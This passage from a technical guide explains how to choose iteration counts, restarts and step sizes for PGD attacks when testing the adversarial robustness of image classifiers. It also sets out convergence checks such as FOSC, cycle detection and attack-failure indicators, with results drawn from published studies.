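The curve flattens as pixel values reach the edge of their allowed range. By the seventh step, most of them can move only if their gradient changes sign. The curve also flattens early because Yang and colleagues chose the step size by grid search, from values between $0.2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 model with steps of $\varepsilon/4$, and its accuracy fell another 4.2 percentage points between 7 and 20 steps.

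On average, each change in the table is a little less than half the one before. If that pattern continued, the remaining steps together would lower accuracy by about another 0.2 points. But for some models, accuracy keeps falling for much longer.

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, proposed a replacement for adversarial training that needs less computation. Logit squeezing penalises large logits and adds random noise to the training images, but uses no adversarial examples. They took a CIFAR-10 model trained this way and attacked it at a radius of 8/255, using the margin loss and increasing numbers of steps. The last column below gives the average fall in accuracy per doubling of the number of steps.

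| Steps | Robust accuracy | Fall per doubling of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.73% | |
| 40 | 45.33% | 4.40 |
| 100 | 42.36% | 2.25 |
| 400 | 41.58% | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 40.94% | 0.48 |

The squeezed model's accuracy fell by 8.79 points as the number of steps increased, although Shafahi and colleagues concluded that more steps do not greatly affect its robustness. Each doubling of the steps lowered accuracy at least as much after 400 steps as between 100 and 400. The fall also reversed their main comparison, which was with the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. With 20 steps and the margin loss, the squeezed model was 2.83 points more accurate than that model. At 1,000 steps, its accuracy was 3.1 points below the other model's 44.04% under AutoAttack. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their model is the less robust of the two under such strong attacks.

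The loss is the same throughout the table, so the fall in accuracy comes from the number of steps. The paper's main text is less clear about the cause because it compares 49.86%, from nine cross-entropy runs, with 40.94%, from the margin loss. At 20 steps, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss had already lowered accuracy from 52.30% to 49.73%.

Their CIFAR-100 results use cross-entropy throughout and include an adversarially trained model for comparison.

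| Model | 7 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing, 80,000 training iterations | 30.68% | 22.91% | 18.69% | 18.09% |
| Logit squeezing, 160,000 training iterations | 37.08% | 30.91% | 26.47% | 26.00% |
| Adversarial training | 20.08% | 17.08% | 16.49% | 16.50% |

The adversarially trained model had settled by 100 steps, while both squeezed models were still losing about half a point between 100 and 200. The first squeezed model appears to be 10.6 points more robust than the adversarially trained one with seven steps, but the lead shrinks to 1.6 points with 200. A small budget therefore overestimates the robustness of some models more than others, so a ranking based on it can be wrong.

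### Adversarial logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained a classifier to give similar logits to an image and to an adversarially altered copy of it. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under attack at a radius of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for their own version of adversarial training and 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

All their ImageNet attacks targeted particular wrong labels. They ran several kinds of attack and reported the lowest accuracy. The multi-step attacks used at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could move a pixel value by at most 20/255, although its two limits can be 32/255 apart. With uniform random starts, up to three in eight pixel values could not reach the limit the attack was pushing them towards.

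Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, started with the evaluation code that Kannan and colleagues had released. They found that raising the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100 significantly reduced the model's accuracy, but they gave no figure for this change alone.

They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged. With randomly chosen target labels, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The classifier gave the target label for 98.6% of the images and another wrong label for the remaining 0.8%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

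The attack code and the model changed along with the step count, so the fall from 27.9% to 0.6% does not isolate the effect of the step count. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. Both figures are for targeted attacks with the same radius and full access to the model. Dropping the target label changed the result by only 0.5 points at the full budget.

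Engstrom and colleagues also compared the paired model with a naturally trained one. PGD generally needed more steps on the paired model, but at 16/255 both models ended with roughly 0% accuracy. The paired model's training had slowed the search without removing the adversarial examples. A tester who ran only 10 or 20 steps could easily mistake the slower search for robustness.

### A grid search followed by thousands of restarts

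In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) kept each model fixed while strengthening the attack. They first searched a grid of step sizes and iteration counts, then repeated the chosen attack from many random starts. Each test used 1,000 images.

The settings differed by dataset:

- On MNIST, at a radius of 0.3, the default attack took 40 steps of $\varepsilon/30$. The tuned attack took 200 steps of about $0.65\varepsilon$, and the final test repeated it 10,000 times.
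- On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet), at a radius of 16/255, the default was 10 steps of $\varepsilon/8$. The tuned attack took 400 steps of $\varepsilon/4$, and the final test repeated it 100 times.

Clean logit pairing (first row below) encourages a model to produce similar logits for randomly chosen pairs of unaltered training images. The Tiny ImageNet attacks used random target labels, and the other attacks were untargeted.

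| Dataset and training method | Default, one run | Tuned, one run | Tuned, many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
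| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

The Tiny ImageNet test used an adversarial logit pairing model that Kannan and colleagues released. Accuracy fell by 28.2 points while the model, radius, loss and kind of target stayed the same. This drop is better evidence for the effect of attack settings than the original ImageNet comparison, in which the model had changed too.

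The tuned attack changes both the step size and the number of steps from the default, so the table does not separate their effects. On CIFAR-10, ten default steps could move a pixel value by only 20/255 out of a possible 32/255. Part of the adversarially trained model's fall from 16.0% to 7.6% may therefore have occurred because the tuned attack could move pixel values further.

The last two columns differ only in the number of runs. On the squeezed MNIST model, restarts lowered accuracy by 34.0 points, slightly more than the 31.6 points from tuning. On the squeezed CIFAR-10 model, restarts lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, compared with 20.0 from tuning, but the CIFAR-10 test used far fewer restarts.

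Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final loss of all 10,000 runs for individual MNIST images. For some images, only a few starting points led to a loss high enough to guarantee an error. If the other runs had settled at poor local maxima, no practical number of extra steps would have helped them.

The stronger attacks reversed a ranking on each of the three datasets. Under the default attack on CIFAR-10, logit squeezing appeared to be 11 points better than adversarial training, but after tuning and restarts it was 5 points worse. On MNIST, adding adversarial logit pairing to adversarial training seemed to help by 1.4 points with one default run and 1.1 points with one tuned run, but after 10,000 runs the combined model was 2.3 points behind adversarial training alone. On Tiny ImageNet, the adversarial logit pairing model was 6.3 points ahead of adversarial training under the default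 attack and 12.7 points behind after tuning and restarts.

### When longer runs help and when restarts help

A longer run helps when the search is still making progress at the end of its budget, while a restart helps when it has settled in a region without adversarial examples or entered a cycle.

Suppose a tester can run at most 1,000 gradient steps per image. For image A, PGD reaches an adversarial example from any starting point, but only after 150 steps. For image B, 30% of starting points lead to an adversarial example within 50 steps, and the rest lead to a local maximum where the search gets stuck. The table shows the chance of finding an adversarial example for each image.

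| Division of 1,000 steps | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 1,000 | 100% | 30% |
| 5 runs of 200 | 100% | 83% |
| 10 runs of 100 | 0% | 97% |
| 20 runs of 50 | 0% | 99.9% |

For image B, the chance that at least one of $R$ independent runs succeeds is $1-(1-p)^R$, where $p$ is the chance per run. If only one start in 100 works, this chance is less than 10% with 10 runs and 63% with 100. More restarts won't break image A if each run is too short. The tester should therefore make the runs long enough for accuracy to level off, then use the rest of the budget for restarts.

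*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) increased iterations before adding restarts when it re-examined a CIFAR-10 defence that combines several networks. The defence had a reported accuracy of 48.4% at a radius of 0.01. PGD reduced accuracy to 20% with 50 iterations and to 10% with 250. More iterations made no further difference, which suggested that the attack had converged. Repeating the 250-iteration attack three times for each image then lowered accuracy to 7%.

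Switching to another attack lowered the model's accuracy to 0%. That attack starts from a misclassified image far outside the allowed radius and moves along the boundary between correct and incorrect classifications towards the original image. A flat accuracy curve for one kind of run therefore shows only that longer runs of the same kind are unlikely to help.

On adversarially trained models, extra steps and random restarts may both add little. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, tested PGD with 4 runs of 25 iterations and, separately, with 5 runs of 100. Both experiments used the margin loss and a cosine step-size schedule starting at $\varepsilon$. The last column below shows results for the larger budget with starting points adapted to the model instead of random ones. The first three models are CIFAR-10 networks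 that keep more than 50% accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Model | 4 runs of 25 | 5 runs of 100 | 5 runs of 100, adapted starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPE, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.78% | 60.65% | 59.61% |
| Self-adaptive training, WideResNet-34-10 | 54.39% | 54.29% | 53.37% |
| OAAT, ResNet-18 | 51.69% | 51.50% | 51.08% |
| Feature scattering, WideResNet-28-10 | 54.63% | 52.98% | 38.08% |

Running five times as many iterations lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points on the first three models, but changing the starting points lowered it by another 0.4 to 1.0 points. A tester who compared only iteration counts would have wrongly concluded that the attack had converged. On feature scattering, which Croce and Hein had identified as a probable case of gradient masking, changing the starting points lowered accuracy by 14.9 points.

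To create a starting point, the method gives each label's logit a weight and takes a few steps that change the weighted sum as much as possible. The weights are random in the first run. In later runs, some take the signs most common among the successful attacks. These starting points therefore differ in how they affect the classifier's output, whereas ordinary random starts differ only in pixel noise.

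### Dividing the budget unevenly

Liu and colleagues also vary the number of iterations by image. Their attack first runs 25 iterations on every image. Before each restart, it ranks the images by loss and drops those with the lowest loss, on the assumption that they are the hardest to break. The share it drops grows by 10 percentage points per restart up to 90%, then more slowly to 97%. The number of iterations per run increases in steps of five, up to 50.

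If every attack failed, the first ten runs would average 210 attack iterations per image. An image that stayed in the test for all ten runs would receive 425, while one dropped before the second run would receive 25. These figures exclude the steps that choose the starting points.

For the PGD attack with adapted starts, dropping images lowered accuracy by a further 0.04 to 0.14 points on the three adversarially trained models and by 1.36 points on the feature scattering model. The complete method left slightly lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47 models tested. On the Carmon model, it left 59.42% accuracy after 2.0 million backward passes, while AutoAttack left 59.53% after 11.7 million.

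Dropped images still count as correctly classified, so the final figure remains a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. But the method relies on the loss to predict which images the attack will later fool. In the MNIST histograms of Mosbach and colleagues, most runs on some images ended at a low loss, and only rare starting points succeeded. The program might drop such an image before trying one of those points, so dividing the budget unevenly suits ordinary adversarially trained models better than models with distorted loss surfaces.

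Running PGD with many restarts and iterations can also produce a tight bound. In 2019, Qin and colleagues ran a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations on their CIFAR-10 model and reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%. Croce and Hein later measured 52.84% with AutoAttack. It was the only one of 49 deterministic models on which AutoAttack did not lower the published accuracy.

The older evaluation used up to 36,000 gradient steps per image, or about 190 million in total for the unbroken images in a test set of 10,000. Liu and colleagues count 10.4 million backward passes for AutoAttack on a TRADES model with almost the same robust accuracy. So a large number of restarts can make up for a less efficient attack, but in this case it took roughly 18 times as much computation.

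### What 1,000 steps cost

The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, so 1,000 steps on every image take

$$50{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 50 \text{ million forward and backward passes.}$$

At an assumed speed of 1,000 images per second, this takes about 14 hours. Ten such runs would take almost six days.

A tester can avoid much of this work. Images that the classifier already gets wrong need no attack, and the others need no further steps after their first success. Let $n$ be the number of images, $c$ the accuracy before the attack, $r$ the accuracy after it, $K$ the maximum number of steps and $m$ the average number of steps to the first success. The cost in gradient steps is then

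$$n\,[\,rK + (c-r)\,m\,].$$

The ImageNet ResNet-50 from the 2020 comparison had a clean accuracy of 63.4%, and PGD with steps of $\varepsilon/4$ left 31.4%. Suppose these figures held for all 50,000 images and that successful attacks took an average of 20 steps:

| Group | Images | Steps without stopping | Steps with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified before the attack | 18,300 | 18.3 million | 0 |
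| Broken by the attack | 16,000 | 16.0 million | 0.32 million |
| Never broken | 15,700 | 15.7 million | 15.7 million |
| Total | 50,000 | 50.0 million | 16.02 million |

The total number of steps falls by 68%, and the running time falls from 14 hours to about four and a half. Stopping at the first success saves 15.7 million steps, and skipping misclassified images saves the other 18.3 million. The program gets the full benefit only if it replaces finished images in each batch with others.

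Nearly all the remaining computation goes to images that the attack never breaks, so robust models take longer to test. If the same attack had left only 1% accuracy, the total would have been about 1.1 million steps, or 19 minutes. Similarly, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, AutoAttack needed 47.1 million forward passes for the Carmon model, but only 3.1 million for a model that it reduced to 1.35% accuracy. Detecting cycles can save further iterations on the unbroken images.

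Restarts also take less compute, because each new run needs to attack only the images that withstood the earlier ones. The saving is small on a robust model, where most images that withstand the first run also withstand the second.

### A procedure for choosing the budget

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues advise testers to check that doubling the number of iterations does not raise the attack's success rate. They also recommend plotting success rate against iterations and trying other step sizes. They expect attacks at a radius of 8/255 to converge within roughly 100 or 1,000 iterations with a step size of 1/255.

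A sensible upper end for a first test is therefore 1,000 iterations, though reaching it doesn't prove that the attack has converged. The adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model above needed no more than 100 iterations, while the squeezed CIFAR-10 model was still losing accuracy between 400 and 1,000.

Recent papers use different budgets. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps with three restarts, and Habibi and colleagues (2026) use 100 iterations with five restarts. Doldo and colleagues (2025) allow up to 1,000 iterations in a single run. The smaller budgets may be adequate for the models in those papers, but a tester should check that they are also adequate for a new defence.

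A pilot on part of the test set makes this check affordable:

1. Draw about 1,000 test images at random and use the same ones throughout. Fix the norm, the radius and the loss.
2. Compare several step sizes in runs of 100 iterations, including at least one step as large as $\varepsilon$. Check that the runs can cross the full allowed range.
3. With the best step size, double the iterations from 100 to 200, 400 and 800, or further if accuracy is still falling. Stop when two doublings in a row break almost no additional images.
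4. Keep that run length and double the number of starting points in the same way, combining the results image by image.
5. Repeat the last comparison with a different loss and at least one different kind of attack. If either breaks many more images, the earlier plateau was misleading, and the search for settings has to start again.
6. Run the chosen attacks on the whole test set.

If the step size is fixed, one long run gives the results for every budget in the pilot. Auto-PGD, cosine schedules and steps of $2.5\varepsilon/N$ require a new run for each budget because their step sizes depend on the total number of iterations.

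The tester should decide in advance what counts as "almost no additional images". On the squeezed CIFAR-10 model, accuracy fell by an average of 0.39 points per doubling between 100 and 400 steps. A tester who set the limit at half a point per doubling would have stopped by 400 steps and missed a further drop of at least 0.64 points. The limit should be well below the difference between models that the test is meant to detect.

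The size of the pilot also matters. If a larger budget breaks none of 1,000 randomly chosen images beyond those already broken, the tester can be 95% confident that it would break fewer than about 0.3% of images in general. With 100 images, the limit is about 3%, which is too large to support a comparison between similar models.

Carlini and colleagues ask testers to report all attack hyperparameters. For PGD and its variants, a reader needs at least the following to repeat the test:

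- the norm, radius and loss, and whether the attack was targeted
- the step size and any schedule or momentum
- the number of iterations per run and the total number of runs
- the starting points, and whether the program counted a success at any iteration or only at the last
- the number of test images and how the tester chose them
- the software and its version
- the accuracy at each budget in the pilot

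Reporting the total number of runs is clearer than reporting the number of restarts, because authors count restarts differently. In Shafahi and colleagues' table, "one restart" gives the same accuracy as a single run, so their nine restarts are nine runs. Another author might not count the first run as a restart, in which case nine restarts would mean ten runs.

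## Checking whether the attack has converged

"The attack has converged" can mean three things:

- The loss has stopped rising.
- The current input is stationary, so the gradient shows no allowed direction in which the loss would rise.
- The allowed set contains no adversarial example.

Each claim is weaker than the next. The one-dimensional search that alternates between 0.25 and 0.5 reaches its highest loss at the first iteration, but neither input is stationary because the loss peaks at 0.3. In the linear classifier whose loss forms a valley, the right end of the interval is stationary, but the misclassified input is at the left end.

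Only a certified method can establish the third claim. The diagnostics below can reveal that an attack has failed, but passing them all does not prove that the model is robust.

### Loss and accuracy curves

The simplest check is to plot two curves against the iteration number. One is the best-so-far loss, the highest loss the search has reached on each image. The other is the share of images the classifier has labelled correctly at every iteration so far. Ideally, both curves are flat well before the end of the run and stay flat when the tester doubles the budget, as in the procedure described earlier. If either is still moving at the last iteration, the run was too short or the steps were too small.

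The average loss over all images can keep rising after accuracy has stopped changing, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and images that the attack has already broken can dominate the average. Suppose an attack has broken 500 of 1,000 images and continues to run on them. If their average loss rises from 4 to 6, the overall average rises by 1, although accuracy has not changed. The loss curve should therefore cover only the unbroken images. The accuracy curve is needed as well, because a rise in loss too small to see on the plot can move an image across the classifier's boundary.

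It also helps to plot the raw loss for a few images the attack has not broken. The best-so-far curve is flat both when the search has settled and when it is jumping between two inputs, but the raw loss zigzags in the second case.

Pintor and colleagues turned the best-so-far curve into a numerical test. Let $B_t$ be the best loss up to iteration $t$ in a run of $N$ iterations. For an attack that raises the loss, their measure is

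$$D = \frac{B_N - B_{N-10}}{B_N - B_0},$$

the share of the total improvement that came in the last ten iterations. They treat the optimisation as incomplete if $D$ is 1% or more. If the best loss rises from 0.20 to 1.25 in the first 90 iterations and reaches 1.27 by the hundredth, $D$ is 0.02/1.07, or 1.9%, and the tester should extend the run or change the step size.

The fixed window of ten iterations suits runs of about 100. It covers all of a ten-step run, so $D$ is 100% whenever the loss has risen at all. In a run of 1,000 iterations, a loss that rises at a constant rate throughout gives a $D$ of exactly 1%, and a loss whose rise has slowed even slightly by the end passes the check. A window of a tenth of the budget would avoid this problem.

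Flat curves support only the first claim, because the loss can level off when the steps shrink too quickly, when a fixed step is too long, or when the gradient has vanished.

### Agreement between restarts

A second check is to run the attack from several random points and compare the final losses for each image. Closely clustered losses suggest that the attack has converged. If a few runs end with much higher losses than the rest, the typical run is stopping at a poor local maximum and the tester needs more starting points.

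The final inputs from different restarts need not match. Mądry and colleagues found that the local maxima for one image were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set. The loss dipped along the line between two maxima but stayed well above its value at a random point. They acknowledged that their 100,000 restarts per image did not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss.

With that many runs, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.003% of starting points lead to a higher loss than any run found. With only ten runs that agree, the tester can be 95% confident only that the figure is below 26%. Mosbach and colleagues found that, on some MNIST images, the attack succeeded only from rare starting points. Ten runs on those images would probably have agreed with one another and missed the adversarial examples.

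The tester should also compare which images each run breaks, because two runs can leave the same accuracy and still break different images.

Agreement between runs also doesn't show that the attack has converged if every run fails for the same reason. For example, if the gradient is zero throughout the allowed set, all runs stay where they started and end with almost the same low loss.

### The first-order stationary condition

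Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure for the second claim. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is the largest increase in loss that the current gradient predicts anywhere in the allowed set. For an original image $x_0$, a current input $x_k$ and the gradient $g$ at $x_k$, it is

$$c(x_k) = \max_{\lVert x - x_0\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \langle x - x_k,\, g\rangle = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 - \langle x_k - x_0,\, g \rangle.$$

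The convergence check computes the radius times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, minus the inner product of the current perturbation and the gradient. The result is never negative, and zero means that the input is stationary. The check adds almost no computation because the attack already computes the gradient.

With a radius of 0.1, a gradient of (3, −1) and a perturbation of (0.1, 0.05), the first term is 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4 and the second is 0.1 × 3 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.25, so the FOSC is 0.15. All of this comes from the second pixel, which has a negative gradient but is 0.15 above its lower limit. The first pixel is already at its upper limit, where its positive gradient pushes it. Moving the second pixel's perturbation to −0.1 raises the second term to 0.4. If the gradient is still (3, −1) at the new input, the FOSC is then 0.

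The FOSC is zero when every pixel with a nonzero gradient is at the limit its gradient points to. This includes inputs where the whole gradient is zero. Both terms are then zero whatever the perturbation, so even an attack that has never left the original image has an FOSC of zero. A small gradient that doesn't round to zero can cause the same problem. With a gradient of (0.003, −0.001) at the original image, the FOSC is 0.0004, so the attack appears to have converged before its first step.

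The tester can guard against this by reporting the size of the gradient next to the FOSC, or by dividing the FOSC by $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$. The ratio is 0.375 in the first example and 1 in the last. A ratio of 1 shows that the search has made no progress towards the point that the gradient indicates. If the gradient is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined, which is also a warning.

The formula also ignores the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. A black pixel with a negative gradient cannot get darker, but the formula still includes a move of $\varepsilon$ for it. On MNIST, where many pixels are black, the FOSC can therefore stay above zero at an input that is stationary. Replacing the limits of $\pm\varepsilon$ with the range over which each pixel can actually move corrects this.

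Wang and colleagues tested the measure on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which they attacked with ten steps of $\varepsilon/4$ at a radius of 8/255. They sorted the resulting inputs into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with a lower FOSC had lower accuracy and higher loss, and both relationships were close to linear. They also followed 20 random images through the attack. The FOSC fell towards zero on all of them, while the loss levelled off at very different values. A tester can therefore use the same FOSC target for every image, but cannot know in advance what final loss to expect. These results come from a network with useful gradients and do not apply to one whose gradients vanish.

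A fixed-step search can stop improving its best loss while the FOSC is still positive. In the earlier two-pixel example, the search cycles between (1, 0) and (1, 0.25), but the best allowed point is (1, 0.1). If the loss is $-(x_1-1.4)^2-(x_2-0.1)^2$, the FOSC alternates between 0.2 and 0.375 and never reaches zero. More steps of the same length would repeat the cycle, so the search needs shorter steps to get closer to the best point.

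*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) links a positive FOSC to changes in the gradient's direction. Suppose the input is a single number and the steps add up to more than $\varepsilon$. If the gradient always had the same sign, the search would end at the limit in that direction, and the FOSC would be 0. A positive value therefore implies that the gradient changed sign during the run. The same argument applies to each pixel value of an image, so a large FOSC after a run with enough total step length suggests an uneven loss surface or steps that are too long.

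### Stopping when an input repeats

Doldo and colleagues use cycles, which fixed steps often produce, to end hopeless runs early. Their program starts from the original image with an empty list of perturbations and repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the gradient and make an ordinary PGD update with a fixed step size.
2. If the classifier errs on the new input, stop and count the image as broken.
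3. If the new perturbation is already on the list, stop and count the attack as a failure.
4. Otherwise, add the perturbation to the list and continue until the budget runs out.

Stopping is safe once a perturbation repeats. Suppose the perturbations at iterations $a$ and $b$ are identical, with $a < b$. Each perturbation depends only on the previous one, so iterations $a+1$ and $b+1$ also match, and so do all later pairs. After iteration $b$, the search therefore only revisits inputs it reached between $a$ and $b$. The program has already found all of those correctly classified, so the run can never succeed.

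The argument fails if anything besides the current input affects the next step. The search with halving steps described earlier visits 0.25, 0.5, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.3125, and only the last is misclassified. A program that stopped at the second visit to 0.25 would miss it. With momentum, using a decay factor of 0.9 and fixed steps of 0.25, the search moves to 0.75 the first time it reaches 0.5 and to 0.25 the second time, because the accumulated gradient has changed. On a model with random components, the gradient can differ between two visits to the same input, so the search may leave the loop. Auto-PGD has both momentum and a changing step size, so the test does not apply to it.

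Storing every perturbation would take a lot of memory, so the program stores a short code, called a hash, computed from each one. In the faster version, the program multiplies the perturbation by a fixed random vector and hashes the resulting number. Two different perturbations could produce the same hash and stop a run too soon, but accuracy was identical to two decimal places with and without cycle detection on all 12 models that Doldo and colleagues tested.

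The savings varied widely. The table shows six of the models, with a budget of 1,000 iterations per image. Both versions of PGD stopped at the first success, so all the savings came from images on which the attack never succeeded.

| Model | Iterations saved | Running time saved | Median iterations on unbroken images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 90.8% | 90.5% | 82 |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem, ImageNet | 41.7% | 40.4% | 578 |
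| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 35.4% | 442 |
| ResNet-18 with generated training images, CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 93.2% | 33 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 96.2% | 96.1% | 34 |
| Adaptive smoothing with EDM, CIFAR-100 | 1.7% | −1.9% | 1,000 |

Cycle detection saved more than 90% of the iterations on seven of the 12 models and less than 2% on the two adaptive smoothing models. On those two, most runs on unbroken images reached the limit of 1,000 iterations without repeating an input, and hashing made the test slightly slower. With a budget of 100 iterations, cycle detection saved between 20% and 60% on several models.

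Cycles can also be detected by comparing the directions of the steps. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In one run on the Carmon model, the similarity between successive sign vectors settled at about 0.7, while the similarity between sign vectors two steps apart reached 1, as it must in a cycle of two. A similarity of 0.7 means that 15% of the signs change at each step, so about 460 of the 3,072 pixel values were still moving back and forth, while the step signs for the rest stayed the same.

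Unlike a flat loss curve, a repeated input proves that a run is finished, but only for that starting point, step size and loss. The timing of the repeats also matters. If the gradient is exactly zero, the perturbation does not change and the program detects a "cycle" at the second iteration. Many stops that early are a sign of vanished gradients rather than efficient searches.

### Steps to success

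The number of steps before each image is first misclassified is easy to record, and a histogram of these counts shows whether the attack is still succeeding on new images near the end of the budget. Ideally, nearly all successes come early and none come in the last part of the run. If some come in the final iterations, a longer run would probably succeed on more images.

In the tests by Doldo and colleagues, the median number of steps among the broken images was three on 11 of the 12 models and two on the other. The means ranged from 2.95 to 7.96. These runs started at the original image with steps of $\varepsilon/4$, so three steps could move a pixel value by at most $0.75\varepsilon$. At least half of the broken images therefore had an adversarial example within three quarters of the radius. The median gives little information about how many steps the harder images need.

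The mean is more informative here. On the adaptive smoothing model with EDM, PGD broke 4,028 images in an average of 7.96 steps, with a median of two. That is about 20,000 more steps in total than if each image had taken three. Forty images that took 500 steps each would account for the difference, and if the attack had missed those 40, the measured accuracy would have been 0.4 percentage points higher.

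A model that slows an attack down may still not be robust, as tests of adversarial logit pairing showed. Engstrom and colleagues investigated why the attack was slow by plotting the loss surface around individual test images. They changed each image by varying amounts in two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random vector of +1s and −1s, and computed the loss at each combination. A smooth slope along the gradient direction is a good sign. On the model trained with logit pairing, the surface was sometimes bumpier, with a dip in the loss close to the original image. Such a plot can explain why an attack is slow, but it covers only two of the many directions in which an image can change.

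### Loss, gradient directions and failure times compared

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* compares several of these diagnostics on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images. It uses three versions of one small convolutional network, one trained normally and two trained adversarially at radii of 0.1 and 0.2. For each model, it records 20-step PGD runs on 3,000 correctly classified images, with one random start per image and a radius of 0.1.

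| Measurement | Trained at radius 0.1 | Trained at radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at radius 0.1 | 72.98% | 75.26% |
| Robust accuracy at radius 0.2 | 8.35% | 68.24% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients at the first step | 0.758 | 0.198 |

The two adversarially trained models had very similar average loss curves, with final values only 0.052 apart. The paper concludes that loss curves and gradient directions do not reliably show how robust a model is, but that the number of steps to failure clearly separates the models. The normally trained network failed on most images at the first update, the model trained at 0.1 failed at widely varying steps, and the model trained at 0.2 still classified many images correctly through all 20 steps.

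The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the loss curves come from attacks at a radius of 0.1, where the two adversarially trained models differ by only 2.28 percentage points in robust accuracy, so one would expect similar curves. The 60-point gap appears at a radius of 0.2, for which the paper shows no loss curves. The gradient directions differed strongly at the first step, although the abstract describes them as similar, and the model with the less consistent directions was more robust.

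The advantage of steps to failure is also partly built in, because a histogram that includes the survivors contains the run's robust accuracy and so separates models that differ in it. At a radius of 0.1, about 85% of the correctly classified images survived three restarts on one model and 89% on the other, a small difference that makes a clear separation unlikely. With one dataset and one small network, the study supports the modest conclusion that we cannot infer robustness from a smooth loss curve or weakness from inconsistent gradients.

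### When PGD misses adversarial examples that exist

Inconsistent gradients can also stop an attack from making progress. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning and compared them with ordinary classifiers of the same architecture. During reinforcement learning, the network samples a label from its own predicted probabilities, or sometimes picks one entirely at random, and receives a reward if the label is correct.

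On a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, Zou and colleagues ran PGD in the L2 norm with a radius of 7.0 and 250 steps of 0.3. This radius is large, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 0.13. The ordinary model kept 5.00% accuracy and the reinforcement-learning model 55.77%. But when they tested the reinforcement-learning model on adversarial examples made for the ordinary model, its accuracy fell to 8.29%, compared with 48.84% on examples made for it directly in the same test. The examples made for the ordinary model were within the same radius, so PGD on the reinforcement-learning model had failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

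The problem showed up in the cosine similarity between successive gradients. It stayed at about 0.8 on the ordinary model but dropped to low or negative values, around −0.2, on the reinforcement-learning model, so successive steps partly cancelled. In a straight line, 250 steps of 0.3 cover 75, more than ten times the radius. But if the directions are unrelated, the random-walk rule gives a typical distance of $0.3\sqrt{250}$, or about 4.7, which falls short of the boundary at 7.0.

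Zou and colleagues also blame small gradients, which averaged about 0.1 in length during the attack, compared with 0.6 on the ordinary model. Small gradients make the loss rise less per step, but they don't shorten the steps, because every step in the L2 attack has the same length. Testing longer steps would help separate the effect of the changing directions from that of the step size.

Accuracy at different radii was another warning sign. As the radius increased from 0.5 to 7.0, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 53.86% to 5.00%, while the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy fell only from 71.17% to 55.77%. Testers should suspect the attack when a radius 14 times as large lowers accuracy so little.

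The apparent robustness also depended on the norm. Under 100 iterations of L-infinity PGD at a radius of 8/255, the reinforcement-learning model kept 15.76% accuracy and the ordinary one 13.35%. Changing to sign steps and a different set of allowed perturbations removed nearly all of the difference between the models.

### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues combined checks of this kind into six indicators, each with a suggested remedy. One is the test for incomplete optimisation described above. The other five are:

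- **Unavailable gradients:** the gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it. The remedy is to replace the faulty component with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients.
- **Unstable loss:** the loss changes by an average of 10% or more between the input and 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001. The remedy is to average over such random changes.
- **Silent success:** the search found a misclassified input but returned a different one. The remedy is to keep the best input.
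- **Transfer failure:** the attack fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself. The remedy is to attack the complete model.
- **Unconstrained failure:** the attack fails even without a limit on the perturbation, although images of every class are then within reach. The remedy is to change the loss.

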